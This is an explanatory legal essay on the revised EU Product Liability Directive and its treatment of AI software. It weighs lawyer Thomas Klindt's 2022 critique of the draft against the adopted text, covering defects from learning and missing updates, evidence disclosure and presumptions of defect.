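# Thomas Klindt on the revised EU Product Liability Directive and AI software

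## Who is Thomas Klindt, and what has he said about the reform?

Thomas Klindt is a German lawyer who specialises in product liability, the law that decides who pays when a defective product injures people or damages their property. He is a partner in the Munich office of the law firm Noerr, where he mainly advises industry, and he teaches European product and technology law at the University of Bayreuth. In December 2022 he published a short and pointed comment on the European Commission's proposal to replace the EU's 1985 product liability rules. The proposal brought software, including AI systems, under strict liability, which means that a manufacturer owes compensation for the damage its defective product causes, whether or not it was at fault.

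After two years of negotiation, the proposal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the Directive). The Berlin law professor Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, describes it as a complete overhaul of the 1985 directive, with digitalisation as a main focus. Klindt wrote about the draft, so each of his points needs checking against the adopted text.

### How product liability works in Germany

An injured person in Germany can sue a manufacturer on two legal grounds. One is fault-based producer liability under section 823 of the Civil Code, a general clause on wrongful damage that does not mention products, so the courts had to work out the details. Klindt retells that history in PHi's *Jubiläumsausgabe 2022* (2022), the anniversary issue of a liability insurance journal. In 1915 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, still expected the injured user to prove that the manufacturer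 could have foreseen and avoided the damage. The manufacturer could also free itself from liability for its employees. Hardly anyone had good prospects in court under these rules, and Klindt thinks this is why the decision remained the only one of its kind for so long.

Mass production after the Second World War made the gap harder to ignore, because neither the manufacturer nor the shop might be responsible for a dangerous product. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice shifted the burden of proof in a case about a faulty poultry vaccine. Once the claimant had shown that a defective product caused the harm, the manufacturer had to prove that it was not at fault. Klindt states the rule more broadly, saying that the manufacturer had to prove there was no defect. Under section 823, manufacturers are liable for mistakes in design, production and instructions, and for failing to monitor their products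 after sale.

Strict liability came later, with Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive), which the Council of the European Community adopted on 25 July 1985. Germany implemented it through its Product Liability Act, which took effect on 1 January 1990. An injured person can bring claims under both the Act and section 823. Under the Act, the claimant does not have to prove fault, only that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage.

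Suppose the software in a heating controller fails and a burst pipe floods the cellar. The owner has to show that the controller lacked the safety a person may expect, that the water damaged the cellar, and that the defect caused the damage. The owner does not have to show that the programmers were careless, but may still lose, because proving that software is defective can be difficult and expensive for someone who has never seen the code. The Directive keeps these three requirements, but according to Noerr's *New Product Liability Directive* (2024), a client note from Klindt's firm, new presumptions may let a claimant succeed by showing that a defect or a causal link is likely.

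### From the draft to 9 December 2026

A directive requires each member state to write its rules into national statute by a deadline. The state's courts then apply that statute, interpreting it in light of the directive. The directive itself does not usually give an injured person a claim against a company, so a German claimant will rely on the Product Liability Act, whose old version dates from 1989.

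The Commission presented its draft on 28 September 2022. According to Clyde & Co's *The EU's new Product Liability Directive (from a German perspective)* (2024), the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a final text on 14 December 2023, and Parliament approved it on 12 March 2024. The Council approved it on 10 October 2024, and it appeared in the EU's official journal, the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union (2024), on 18 November. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024), the Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to implement it in national law. The 2022 draft had allowed them only twelve months. Germany needed nearly all of the longer period, and the Bundestag passed its new Act in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des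 Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

The revised directive's entry into force in 2024 only started the period in which national parliaments must turn it into law. It changed nothing for people injured by a product. Which rules apply to a claim depends on when the product went on the market. Products from before the changeover stay under the 1985 rules, so German courts will have to apply both regimes for years.

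### A lawyer for industry

Klindt studied law in Münster, has specialised in administrative law since 2003 and joined his present firm, Noerr, in 2005. According to Noerr, he has handled many cross-border recalls, including the required notifications to market surveillance authorities, which can take unsafe products off the market. He also heads the firm's work on legal crisis management. In 2008 the *Financial Times* named him European Legal Innovator of the Year for changing attitudes to compliance in Germany.

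Universität Bayreuth's staff page, *RA Prof. Dr. Thomas Klindt, Partner Noerr LLP*, also lists him as an honorary professor, a title German universities give to practitioners who teach alongside their main job. He co-edits several journals, including one on product compliance and one on law and the car industry, and edits a commentary on the Product Safety Act, a book that explains the statute section by section. The legal publisher C.H. Beck published its third edition, *Produktsicherheitsgesetz ProdSG* (Klindt, 2021). Product safety law, which is easily confused with product liability law, determines which products may go on sale and lets authorities step in before anyone is hurt, whereas product liability law deals with compensation afterwards. Klindt knows product safety law at least as well as product liability law, and in his comments on the reform he repeatedly recognises ideas that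 product safety lawyers have used for years.

Legal 500, a directory that ranks law firms, names Klindt and his colleague Arun Kapoor as joint heads of Noerr's product liability practice. The clients it lists for the practice include the vehicle manufacturer Magna Steyr, the car parts supplier Eberspächer, Procter & Gamble, the online retailer Zalando and the insurer AXA France. These companies would be defendants in a product liability case, or insure the defendants. A lawyer with such clients will notice early what a new rule costs manufacturers, so Klindt is a good source on that, but he has less reason to dwell on people harmed by a product. His comment on the draft doesn't discuss how they should prove a defect in software that only the manufacturer can inspect.

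The kind of work Klindt does also slants his view, though less obviously. In his PHi article, he reports that damages claims by injured users are still fairly rare, while the number of recalls has risen sharply. His reasons include longer supply chains, more technically demanding products, and more active authorities that exchange information almost in real time. His experience therefore comes largely from recalls and dealings with authorities, and less from trials between injured people and manufacturers, even though the part of the reform he attacks hardest concerns those trials.

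To his credit, Klindt can be open about his own stake. In the PHi article he discusses a well-known judgment about nursing beds that posed a fire risk, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that section 823 did not oblige the manufacturer to recall the beds from its business customers. He adds in a footnote that he had advised on the safety measure behind the case and is "not impartial". The claim for recall costs ran into millions, and two lower courts had dismissed it without hearing evidence. Had the Federal Court overturned them, he writes, the case would have become one about his own liability as a lawyer. He still uses the judgment to argue that a clear warning is normally enough to remove a danger, with exceptions such as pacemakers. His comment on the Directive has no such footnote, but when he turns to the disclosure of evidence, he says plainly that he is giving the view of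 industry.

### What he signed and what his firm published

Three signed texts bear on AI, software and the reform. The oldest is an interview in Robotics Law Journal, *Professor Dr Thomas Klindt, Noerr LLP*, dated 1 May 2016, six years before the draft. Klindt was then an expert on product liability for Plattform Industrie 4.0, a body the German government had set up on the digitalisation of industry. He thought that existing EU law would produce reasonable results "at least for the near future" and that judges could develop it further, though he expected the principles to need adapting once systems learned by themselves. For quick legal certainty, he preferred voluntary self-regulation by companies, which could later form the basis of legislation. He reasoned that case law takes time and that many firms already dealt with the legal problems of robotics by contract. However, such contracts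 can settle only how the parties share a loss, such as between a robot maker and its supplier, and do not bind a passer-by whom the robot injures.

The second text, the PHi article *Quo vadis, Produkthaftung?*, appeared in December 2022, but Klindt evidently finished the passage on the reform before the Commission's draft came out at the end of September, so the article is not a reaction to the draft's wording. He writes that the Commission "is planning" a successor to the 1985 directive, cites a planning paper from 2021, and says it remained to be seen whether the plan to cover software would succeed. The article is good evidence of how he read the old law and of his doubts about bringing cybersecurity into product safety, for which he refers to his earlier piece in the magazine *Die Versicherungspraxis*.

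The one remaining signed text in which Klindt goes through the draft itself is *Produkthaftungsrichtlinie* (Klindt 2022), a single page at the front of the business law weekly *Betriebs-Berater* of 5 December 2022. An opening page has room for a verdict and a few reasons, but not for footnotes or a careful treatment of opposing arguments. It offers little basis for a theory of AI liability, and it would be unfair to treat it as one.

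Noerr published *Tougher rules for product liability in Europe* (2022) on 29 September 2022, the day after the draft came out, without naming an author. A business association in New York sent its members a copy that names Kapoor and Klindt as contacts at the end, but this doesn't show that they wrote it. The note lists ten changes, nearly all of which disadvantage companies, including the end of the €500 deductible for property damage and of the €85 million ceiling for personal injury. According to the note, the draft offers industry no relief.

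The note and Klindt's signed comment agree on disclosure of evidence, but they differ enough on other points that one cannot substitute for the other. The firm's note expresses curiosity about the cybersecurity requirements, while Klindt objects to them. The note also lists the new liability of fulfilment service providers, companies that store, pack and ship goods for a seller, among the biggest surprises of the draft. Klindt mentions the same rule without alarm, as something familiar from product safety law.

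The firm's November 2024 note on the final text has an even weaker connection to Klindt. Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' notes, lists Noerr's *New Product Liability Directive* (2025) with Kapoor's name, not Klindt's. The note's warning that strict liability is "a sharp sword" comes from the firm.

No signed comment by Klindt from 2023 to 2026 on the final Directive or the German bill has come to light. He may well have changed his mind on some points since 2022, when the text was still open to negotiation. He stayed active in the field during this time. A brochure by the legal publisher Nomos lists him as one of three moderators at a product compliance conference in Düsseldorf on 13 March 2025, with product liability on the programme. At a seminar for practitioners run by Audi (2025) that September, he spoke about official monitoring and recalls, while other speakers covered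 product liability. Lexxion's speaker page, *Prof. Dr. Thomas Klindt*, lists him for a February 2027 conference in Vienna on the regulation of military AI.

### His position on the 2022 draft

The title of Klindt's *Betriebs-Berater* comment translates roughly as "Known and proven. And yet revised", and much of the comment is similarly calm. He calls a good part of the draft sufficiently modern. One rule would make a fulfilment service provider the substitute defendant if the manufacturer, its authorised representative and the importer were all based outside the EU. Another would make a substantial modification, a change after sale large enough for the result to count as a new product, a separate ground of liability. Klindt knows this idea from machinery law, where serious accidents often turned out to be caused by someone on site tampering with a machine that had left the factory safe. He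 notes that German courts could already deal with such cases under section 823. He says a planned free public database of product liability judgments from all member states "can only be welcomed".

He also accepts that the legislator should settle by statute whether software is a product, even though he had read the old law the other way. He feels "great unease" about using cybersecurity to test whether a product is defective, because he does not see why a manufacturer should have to make its products resist deliberate attacks by third parties. His main objection, which he puts first, is to the disclosure of evidence, under which a court could order a manufacturer to give relevant documents to a claimant with a plausible case. Klindt thinks this would upset a fair balance in which companies accepted liability without fault and claimants carried a strict burden of proof.

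## Is AI software a product, and when do learning or missing updates make it defective?

Under the old Product Liability Act, a manufacturer was strictly liable only if a "product" had caused the harm, and a product meant a movable thing or electricity. German lawyers agreed that the Act covered embedded software, such as the program inside a washing machine, because it forms part of a physical object. They never agreed on whether it also covered software that reaches the user without a physical object, for example as a download.

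In his PHi article, Klindt says some commentaries on the Act were wrong, under the law as it then stood, to class software as a product even without a data carrier. He doesn't argue the point at length, but adds that product safety law, his own field, also excludes pure software because it has no physical substance. Under the commentaries' reading, the maker of a faulty downloaded program was strictly liable, while under Klindt's, an injured user who had no contract with the maker had only the fault-based claim under section 823.

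Klindt lists Wagner among the opponents of the commentaries' reading, but Wagner still wanted strict liability for software. He proposed applying the Act by analogy, which means that a court admits the wording does not cover a case but extends the rule to it because it is similar in the relevant respects to the cases the rule covers. He had never accepted the popular argument, which he calls a piggyback approach, that software comes under the Act because the disk or USB stick storing it is a movable thing. Downloads made this argument useless in practice. It is also hard to reconcile with the *Krone* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper containing wrong health advice is not a defective product, since a disk is hardly more able than paper to turn information into a product.

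Klindt wrote in December 2022 that the draft would end this "eternal" dispute through legislation. Cloud-based algorithms and the design programs used for 3D printing would both count as products. He did not object to either change.

### What the final definition covers

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) names software as a product. The details are in the recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Recitals are not rules themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 13 of the German version, the European Union's *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lists operating systems, apps and AI systems as examples. Software is a product whether it is stored on the user's device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Klindt read the draft correctly on this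 point.

Information is still not a product, as in *Krone*. This excludes the content of e-books and media files, as well as bare source code, the text that programmers write. Wagner reads the source code exception narrowly because every program is based on source code. In his view, the Directive applies once a company markets the program. But he would exclude an app that spreads false information about edible mushrooms, just as he would an e-book with the same mistake.

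Chatbots are hard to classify under this scheme. Wagner expects far-reaching consequences for large language models such as ChatGPT, yet a chatbot that calls a poisonous mushroom edible makes the same false statement as the app. A claimant would argue that the software malfunctioned while running, and the provider would reply that it only passed on information. Recital 13 offers some support for both arguments, so a court will have to decide between them.

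Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does taking personal data in return, unless the provider uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A manufacturer that builds a free component into a commercial product is liable for defects in that component, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Wagner doubts the exemption was needed, because the Directive applies only to commercial supply anyway. He notes that national tort law still applies to the volunteers.

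Even when AI software counts as a product, the Directive provides compensation only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. If a recruitment program rejects an applicant because of her origin, she has to rely on other laws.

### When software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that EU or national law requires. Expectations are judged by what the public at large may expect, not by what the particular victim expected. The court weighs all the circumstances, including nine listed in the article, one of which is the product's ability to learn.

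Klindt questioned what the draft meant by "to learn" and supposed that the Commission had neural networks and self-learning embedded software in mind. The final text does not define the word either, although Article 4 defines eighteen other terms. But Article 7 now refers to any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale, so a court seldom has to decide whether a system has learned in a technical sense. It can look at how the product's behaviour changed and whether the change made it less safe.

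Under recital 32 in the English version of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Read literally, this would make the manufacturer pay for every accident a learning product causes. Article 7 doesn't support that reading, because it treats learning as one of several circumstances and the claimant must still establish a defect. The weight courts give the recital will matter more than the definition Klindt missed.

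Under the 1985 directive, courts judged a product by the safety people could expect when it went on the market. Under the revised directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the date on which its control ends also counts. Control includes the mere ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else, so a connected product may remain under the manufacturer's control for years after the sale. The revised directive leaves open whether a manufacturer can end its control simply by switching off the update server.

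Klindt was uneasy about deliberate attacks, and he also complained that the draft did not make clear who would set the "safety-relevant" cybersecurity requirements. This complaint still has some merit, because the requirements that Article 7 refers to have to come from other legislation.

The legislator decided against Klindt on deliberate attacks. Under recital 32, a vulnerability can make a product defective, and Article 13 bars courts from reducing the manufacturer's liability because a third party, such as an attacker who exploits a security hole (recital 55), helped cause the damage. The rule is justified because the manufacturer exposed the product to attack by choosing to connect it, and usually only the manufacturer can fix the vulnerability.

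Article 13 applies only if the product is defective for some reason other than the attack itself, such as a security hole that the public need not expect. Klindt's unease would be justified if every successful attack proved a defect. Noerr's 2024 note also links the manufacturer's responsibility for intentional damage by hackers to a product's failure to meet critical cybersecurity requirements. No product withstands every attack, and a manufacturer whose product offers the expected level of security is not liable when an exceptional attacker gets through.

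The same note is wrong about recalls, however. It states that a recall or similar intervention by an authority will lead to a product being "deemed defective". Under Article 7, a recall is one of the circumstances to weigh, whether an authority orders it or the company decides on it, and recital 34 adds that such interventions should not in themselves create a presumption of defectiveness. A company that believed Noerr's version would have a reason to put off a voluntary recall.

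### Klindt's 2016 argument about self-learning systems

Klindt had raised a more basic difficulty in 2016, long before the draft. He told the Robotics Law Journal that personal liability always requires an act based on a human's conscious decision. He argued that such a decision exists as long as a machine carries out algorithms that people wrote, however complex, but not once systems learn by themselves.

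Some lawyers proposed an "ePerson", a legal entity for the machine itself, which injured people could sue. Klindt rejected this because an ePerson would have no assets. Wagner (2023), in *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter*, also rejects the idea and adds that manufacturers or operators would have to fund any capital or compulsory insurance for the ePerson. Holding them liable directly is simpler and doesn't leave victims with losses that exceed the capital or the insured sum.

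Strict liability avoids much of Klindt's difficulty, because the claimant must show that the product was defective but does not have to trace the harmful movement to anyone's decision. Human decisions still matter, however, in judging whether the product was defective. Wagner points out that, at least for design defects, the test still resembles negligence, since the court considers what precautions a reasonable manufacturer would have taken. With a learning system, this means examining the choices made before and after sale about what the system may learn, which limits it cannot override, and how the manufacturer checks the results.

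If those choices were all reasonable and the machine still hurts someone, the victim may get nothing under the Directive. Klindt thought the liability of animal owners might offer a model, and such a rule would have covered this case. Under German law, the keeper of a pet that bites a visitor owes compensation even if nothing was wrong with the pet.

Klindt did not say who would count as the owner. If it is the machine's user, the model resembles the European Parliament's 2020 proposal to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The Commission dropped that proposal, and Wagner approves. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot prevent an accident by taking more care, whereas the manufacturer can make the whole fleet safer. That is a strong argument for placing liability on the manufacturer, but it doesn't explain why liability should depend on a defect. If Klindt's analogy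 were applied to manufacturers, it would be stricter than the law the EU adopted, which is a surprising position for a lawyer who represents industry.

### How Article 11 removes a defence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence, in Article 11(1)(c), suits a product that leaves the factory for good, since rough handling or a bad repair may have damaged it later. It suits software less well, and Article 11(2) restricts it. A court can work through the rule in this order:

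1. The claimant establishes the defect, the damage and the causal link.
2. The manufacturer argues that the defect arose only after the sale.
3. The court looks at the source of the defect. The defence fails if the defect comes from software (including an update), from a related digital service such as live traffic data, from the lack of an update needed to maintain safety, or from a substantial modification.
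4. The court checks whether that source was within the manufacturer's control. If it wasn't, the defence is available again.

Under recital 51, the supply or installation of an update is beyond the manufacturer's control where, for example, the owner does not install an update the manufacturer has provided. The recital also states that the Directive does not impose any obligation to provide updates. Wagner finds it puzzling that the legislator added this sentence. A customer cannot use the Directive to demand an update, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one must pay for the resulting damage, which will feel much like an obligation to most companies.

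The manufacturer still has other defences. It is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Under recital 52, however, if the product is still under the manufacturer's control, that time includes the whole period of control. The manufacturer therefore loses this defence if a flaw that no expert could have found in the year of sale is well known two years later, while it still controls the product.

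### Is a warning enough?

Klindt, however, takes the view that a clear warning normally makes a recall unnecessary under section 823. According to his PHi article, the lower courts in the care-bed case, on which he had advised, reasoned that the manufacturer owed only a warning to take the beds out of service. An owner who then has to repair a bed or do without it suffers a loss of use, which is a matter for the sales contract, not tort law. As Klindt acknowledges, it is still undecided whether consumers, unlike business customers, can demand a recall.

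The Directive does not overturn this, since it creates no duty to recall and section 823 continues to apply beside it. But a manufacturer that has sent a warning may still be strictly liable if the product later hurts someone. Under recital 31, a warning supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The recital doesn't mention warnings sent after the sale, so it doesn't rule out Klindt's argument. However, Article 11(2) refers to missing updates, and a warning is not an update.

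His argument also depends on the kind of product. Repairing thousands of beds is expensive, and an unused bed is unlikely to catch fire. A warning alone looks much less adequate for a connected machine, which may keep running because its owner never read the emailed warning, and which the manufacturer can often repair remotely at little cost.

### When a change creates a new product

Klindt knew the idea of a substantial modification from product safety law, and under Article 4 courts first look to the thresholds in that law. Where there are none, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets the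 product is liable as its manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect is in a part it did not affect. Wagner notes that the rule does not apply to someone who tunes cars as a hobby, because it covers only commercial activity.

Under recital 40, a software update or the continuous learning of an AI system can also amount to a substantial modification. The product then counts as newly marketed on the day of the change, and the ten-year limit on claims under the Directive starts again. Ordinary updates do not restart it, so a manufacturer that foresaw a certain kind of learning in its risk assessment can argue that the old period continues. The manufacturer can still be liable during that period.

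### A robot mower, 2027 to 2030

Suppose a manufacturer sells an internet-connected robot mower in 2027. The mower maps the garden by itself and adjusts its route as it learns. It later begins to mow a strip along an open boundary where the neighbours' children play. In 2029 the mower misses a safety update that would have improved its detection of people, and in 2030 it injures a neighbour's child.

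The Directive applies because of the year of sale. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the starting date so that the new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", had left products placed on the market on 9 December under neither directive.

The new route is probably not a substantial modification. A mower that maps gardens is meant to find new routes, and a competent risk assessment will have foreseen this. If no product safety rule sets a different threshold, the ten-year period runs from 2027, and the accident falls well within it. The route alone does not make the mower defective either, but a court will very likely find that the public may expect a mower to stop for a child wherever it has learned to go. Children behave unpredictably, and recital 31 counts their foreseeable behaviour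 as part of reasonably foreseeable use. A warning in the manual to keep children away will not protect the manufacturer from liability.

If the manufacturer never supplied the update, it might argue that the mower met every expectation in 2027 and became unsafe only later, when standards and knowledge had advanced. Article 11(2) blocks this defence, because the mower lacked an update that the manufacturer could have supplied. If an attacker had steered the mower at the child through an unpatched security hole that made the mower defective, the attacker's involvement would not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

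The case is harder if the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner ignored it. The manufacturer did not control the installation, so it may again try to prove that the defect arose after the sale. This defence can succeed only if the detection software was safe enough in 2027, because otherwise the defect already existed when the mower went on the market. Under Article 7, a later improvement such as this update is not enough to prove that the earlier version was defective.

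If the manufacturer is liable, the owner's carelessness does not reduce the compensation it owes the neighbour's child, because the owner is a third party. If the mower had injured the owner instead, the court could have reduced or refused the owner's compensation. The child's parents need to show what the mower's software did that afternoon, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence.

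## What must a manufacturer disclose, and when is a defect presumed?

German civil procedure has traditionally required each party, including claimants such as the parents in the mower case, to supply its own facts and evidence. The court does not investigate on its own. Section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure relaxes this rule slightly by allowing a court to order a party to produce documents in its possession. But one of the parties must have referred to those documents, and the parents can hardly refer to an internal test report they don't know exists. Wagner points out that the section does not cover other kinds of evidence and that the court cannot enforce its order.

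### Klindt's argument about fair balance

Klindt wrote that the disclosure rule in Article 8 of the 2022 draft went "massively" beyond section 142 and would intrude on practically every system of civil procedure in continental Europe.

Klindt argues that disclosure upsets a fair balance. In his account, the manufacturer accepts strict liability, and in return the claimant carries a clear and demanding burden of proof. Disclosure relieves the claimant of part of that burden, because the manufacturer has to hand over material for the case against itself, but the manufacturer's liability stays as strict as before.

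Klindt called the proposal an unexpected blow to the back of the head and wondered how much of this European industrial policy would tolerate. All of it was accepted, and Wagner saw no opposition from industrial interest groups during the negotiations. He finds it puzzling that they accepted the new rules on evidence and also gave up the liability cap and the deductible. He suggests two reasons: the flood of claims feared in 1985 never came, and most consumer goods now come from outside the EU, so European industry associations had less to defend.

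The proposal had precedents. The EU had already required disclosure in intellectual property cases in 2004 and in claims for damages against cartels in 2014, and Germany had written both requirements into its statutes. Noerr's 2022 note therefore goes too far in calling such disclosure "unknown in German civil proceedings so far". Klindt is right, though, that an ordinary accident victim had nothing comparable. According to Wagner, German liability law either accepted the victim's difficulty or eased it by other means, such as reversing the burden of proof.

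### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the adopted disclosure rule. Once a claimant has gone to court and presented facts and evidence that make the claim for compensation plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. In *Product Risks Today* (2025), a client note, the law firm Freshfields asks whether a logically coherent claim is enough. Article 9's wording suggests that it isn't, since the claimant must present evidence as well as facts, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is needed.

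The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the interests of both parties and of third parties, especially in confidential information and trade secrets. Under Recital 42 of the German version, the European Parliament and Council's *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024), courts should prevent untargeted searches for irrelevant information. Under the same recital, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. National law determines how specific a request must be.

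The draft, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces, already contained several of these limits. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2022 draft, Article 8 | Final text, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible | The same |
| Extent of disclosure | Necessary and proportionate | The same |
| Interests in confidentiality and trade secrets | The court must consider them | The same |
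| Special measures to keep trade secrets confidential | During the proceedings | During and after the proceedings |
| Disclosure by the claimant | No rule | Required if the defendant shows that it needs the evidence for its defence |
| Understandable form | No rule | The court may require it of either party if the cost and effort are proportionate |
| Disclosure before a lawsuit | No rule | National rules remain unaffected |

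Klindt's comment mentions the plausibility threshold but omits the protection of trade secrets and the limits on how much a manufacturer must disclose, although both were in the text he was criticising. Someone who read only his comment would think the rule was harsher than it was.

Among the additions, the claimant's duty to disclose helps manufacturers, who could, in Wagner's example, obtain information about earlier illnesses that might explain an injury. But the cost of the rule on presenting evidence in understandable form will fall mostly on manufacturers, since they hold most of the technical material. Freshfields reads the rule as meant to let claimants use the evidence without needing an expert.

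The industry's concern about trade secrets deserves the most sympathy of its arguments. At a Bundestag hearing on 13 April 2026 (*Protokoll der 31*, 2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) described how a competitor might secretly fund a collective claim to get at a robotics start-up's algorithms and source code. He gave no example of this happening, but the danger is easy to see, because disclosure cannot be undone once a competitor has read the code.

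Under Recital 45, courts should at least be able to restrict documents and hearings to a limited number of people, or release only redacted versions. Kulaga wanted Germany to go further and introduce an in-camera procedure, in which the court sees the secret material but the opposing party does not. Wagner (2026) also called for one in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, his written opinion for the same hearing. The drawback is that a claimant can't easily challenge evidence shown only to the judge.

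### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds rebuttable presumptions. Three situations lead to a presumed defect:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
- The claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that bursts.

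The first presumption is meant to make defendants comply, but Freshfields notes that the Directive does not define a failure to disclose. A missed deadline might count, as might a technically complete answer that nobody can understand. Freshfields expects many defendants to disclose more than they must, to be safe.

The second presumption is hard to reconcile with Article 7, under which a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective. Wagner (2026) objects that a breach of the same safety rule cannot both establish a defect and merely raise a presumption of one. The difference matters because a manufacturer may rebut a presumption but not a finding of defect. Wagner expects the EU's Court of Justice to settle the point.

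Under the third presumption, in both the draft and the final text, an obvious malfunction leads the court to presume the defect. Noerr's 2022 note wrongly describes this as a presumption of the causal link between defect and damage. The claimant must first show that the malfunction caused the damage, so the note's conclusion that injured people will no longer "have much to prove" is exaggerated.

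Article 10(3) sets out a separate presumption for causation. Once it is clear that the product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Wagner equates this with the German *Anscheinsbeweis*, by which a court infers a cause from the typical course of events.

Article 10(4) applies where the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even though the defendant has disclosed its evidence. If the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court presumes it. Under recital 48, the claimant must argue that the difficulty is excessive but does not have to prove it. In a case about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why its features make causation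 hard to establish.

The draft also required the claimant to show that the product had contributed to the damage, which comes close to proving causation. The negotiators dropped that requirement, but they also tightened the rule by referring to difficulties that remain "despite the disclosure of evidence" in the final text, so a claimant should normally ask for the documents before relying on the presumption.

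Under Article 10(5), the defendant may rebut all of these presumptions. Recital 48 also allows it to contest the conditions for the last one, including whether the difficulties are excessive.

### Does industry now carry the burden of proof?

Freshfields warns of a "de facto reversal of the burden of proof". IADC's *Proposal for a new EU Product Liability Directive*, a paper for defence lawyers, makes the same complaint and adds that the reversal can happen even if the defendant has disclosed everything required. At the Bundestag hearing, Rupert Bellinghausen, a partner at the law firm Linklaters who for thirty years has represented only companies in product liability cases, gave the example of an artificial hip that fails after its owner has run marathons. He thought the manufacturer would find it very hard to rebut a presumption in such a case.

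The complaint is weakest for the first presumption, which a manufacturer can avoid by handing over the evidence, and strongest for Article 10(4), under which a company can obey every safety rule, disclose every document and still face a presumed defect. How easily Article 10(4) applies depends largely on the word "likely". Freshfields reads it as a low standard and fears that judges will skip taking evidence because a case looks complicated. Wagner argues persuasively that the claimant should have to show a probability of more than 50 per cent, because the defendant will dispute the likelihood from the start, and a court that accepts it has in most cases already decided who wins.

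Wagner reads Article 10(4) as lowering the standard of proof without reversing the burden, so the claimant still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Recital 48 supports this reading, because in it the European Parliament and Council expressly aim to avoid a reversal. However, if courts accept a probability well below 50 per cent, the manufacturer will have to prove that a complex product was safe, as Freshfields argues.

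### Does disclosure upset the balance?

In Recital 42, the legislator starts from the same exchange as Klindt but concludes that it is already unfair when only one side knows how the product works, and that disclosure helps to restore fairness.

This is the better argument, because disclosure does not move the burden of proof. A claimant who receives the documents and finds no proof of a defect in them still loses. Klindt's balance therefore depends on how hard it is for the claimant to get evidence, rather than on who must prove the defect. Getting evidence has become harder since 1985. An expert could examine a broken machine, but, as Wagner notes, software leaves no physical object to inspect. Without disclosure, manufacturers would be better protected the less outsiders could understand their products, and nobody agreed to that in 1985.

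The exchange was also less generous to claimants than Klindt implies. Since 1968 they had not needed to prove fault under section 823 either. Strict liability meant manufacturers could no longer escape liability by disproving fault, but it did not increase the claimant's burden of proof in return. If manufacturers received anything in exchange, it was the liability cap and the deductible. Both have now gone, and Klindt would have made a stronger objection if he had opposed losing them together with the old rules on evidence.

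Wagner supports disclosure because he thinks liability should give manufacturers a reason to make their products safer. This works only if injured people can win justified claims. Even Bellinghausen, whose clients resemble Klindt's, told the Bundestag that software and AI need rules that help claimants, because a consumer cannot look inside an AI system.

Klindt compared the draft to Anglo-American disclosure, and Bellinghausen feared that companies would settle weak claims, as in America, because fighting them costs too much. In the US, claimants can sue without evidence of their own if they can expect to get it from the defendant through discovery. Article 9 requires claimants to present some evidence first and limits what they can obtain. Felix Methmann, another expert at the hearing, also rejected the comparison and described the German bill as a targeted way to correct unequal access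 to information. He wanted to go further and give injured people a right to information before they sue, so they could judge their chances.

Pressure to settle remains a concern because collecting and redacting technical files is expensive even if the claim later fails. The German government apparently expects few such disputes. In its bill, published by the Bundestag, it estimates that disclosure and the publication of judgments will together add about €66,000 to the state courts' staff costs. The estimate does not include what companies will spend.

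The DIHK nevertheless renewed the objection in March 2026. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), its comments on the bill, it argued that the disclosure rules contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure. Wagner replied to such complaints that they came too late, because Germany must implement the Directive and may not correct it.

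### What became of the AI Liability Directive

Klindt found the industry's alarm understandable partly because the Commission had proposed a second law, the draft AI Liability Directive, on the same day. He noted that it contained the same disclosure procedure. According to Wagner, the draft would have added rules on access to evidence and presumptions of fault and causation to member states' existing tort law, for claims against both providers and users of AI systems. It created no liability of its own. The directive would have mattered most for discrimination, violations of personality rights such as privacy, and purely financial losses, which the product liability rules do not cover.

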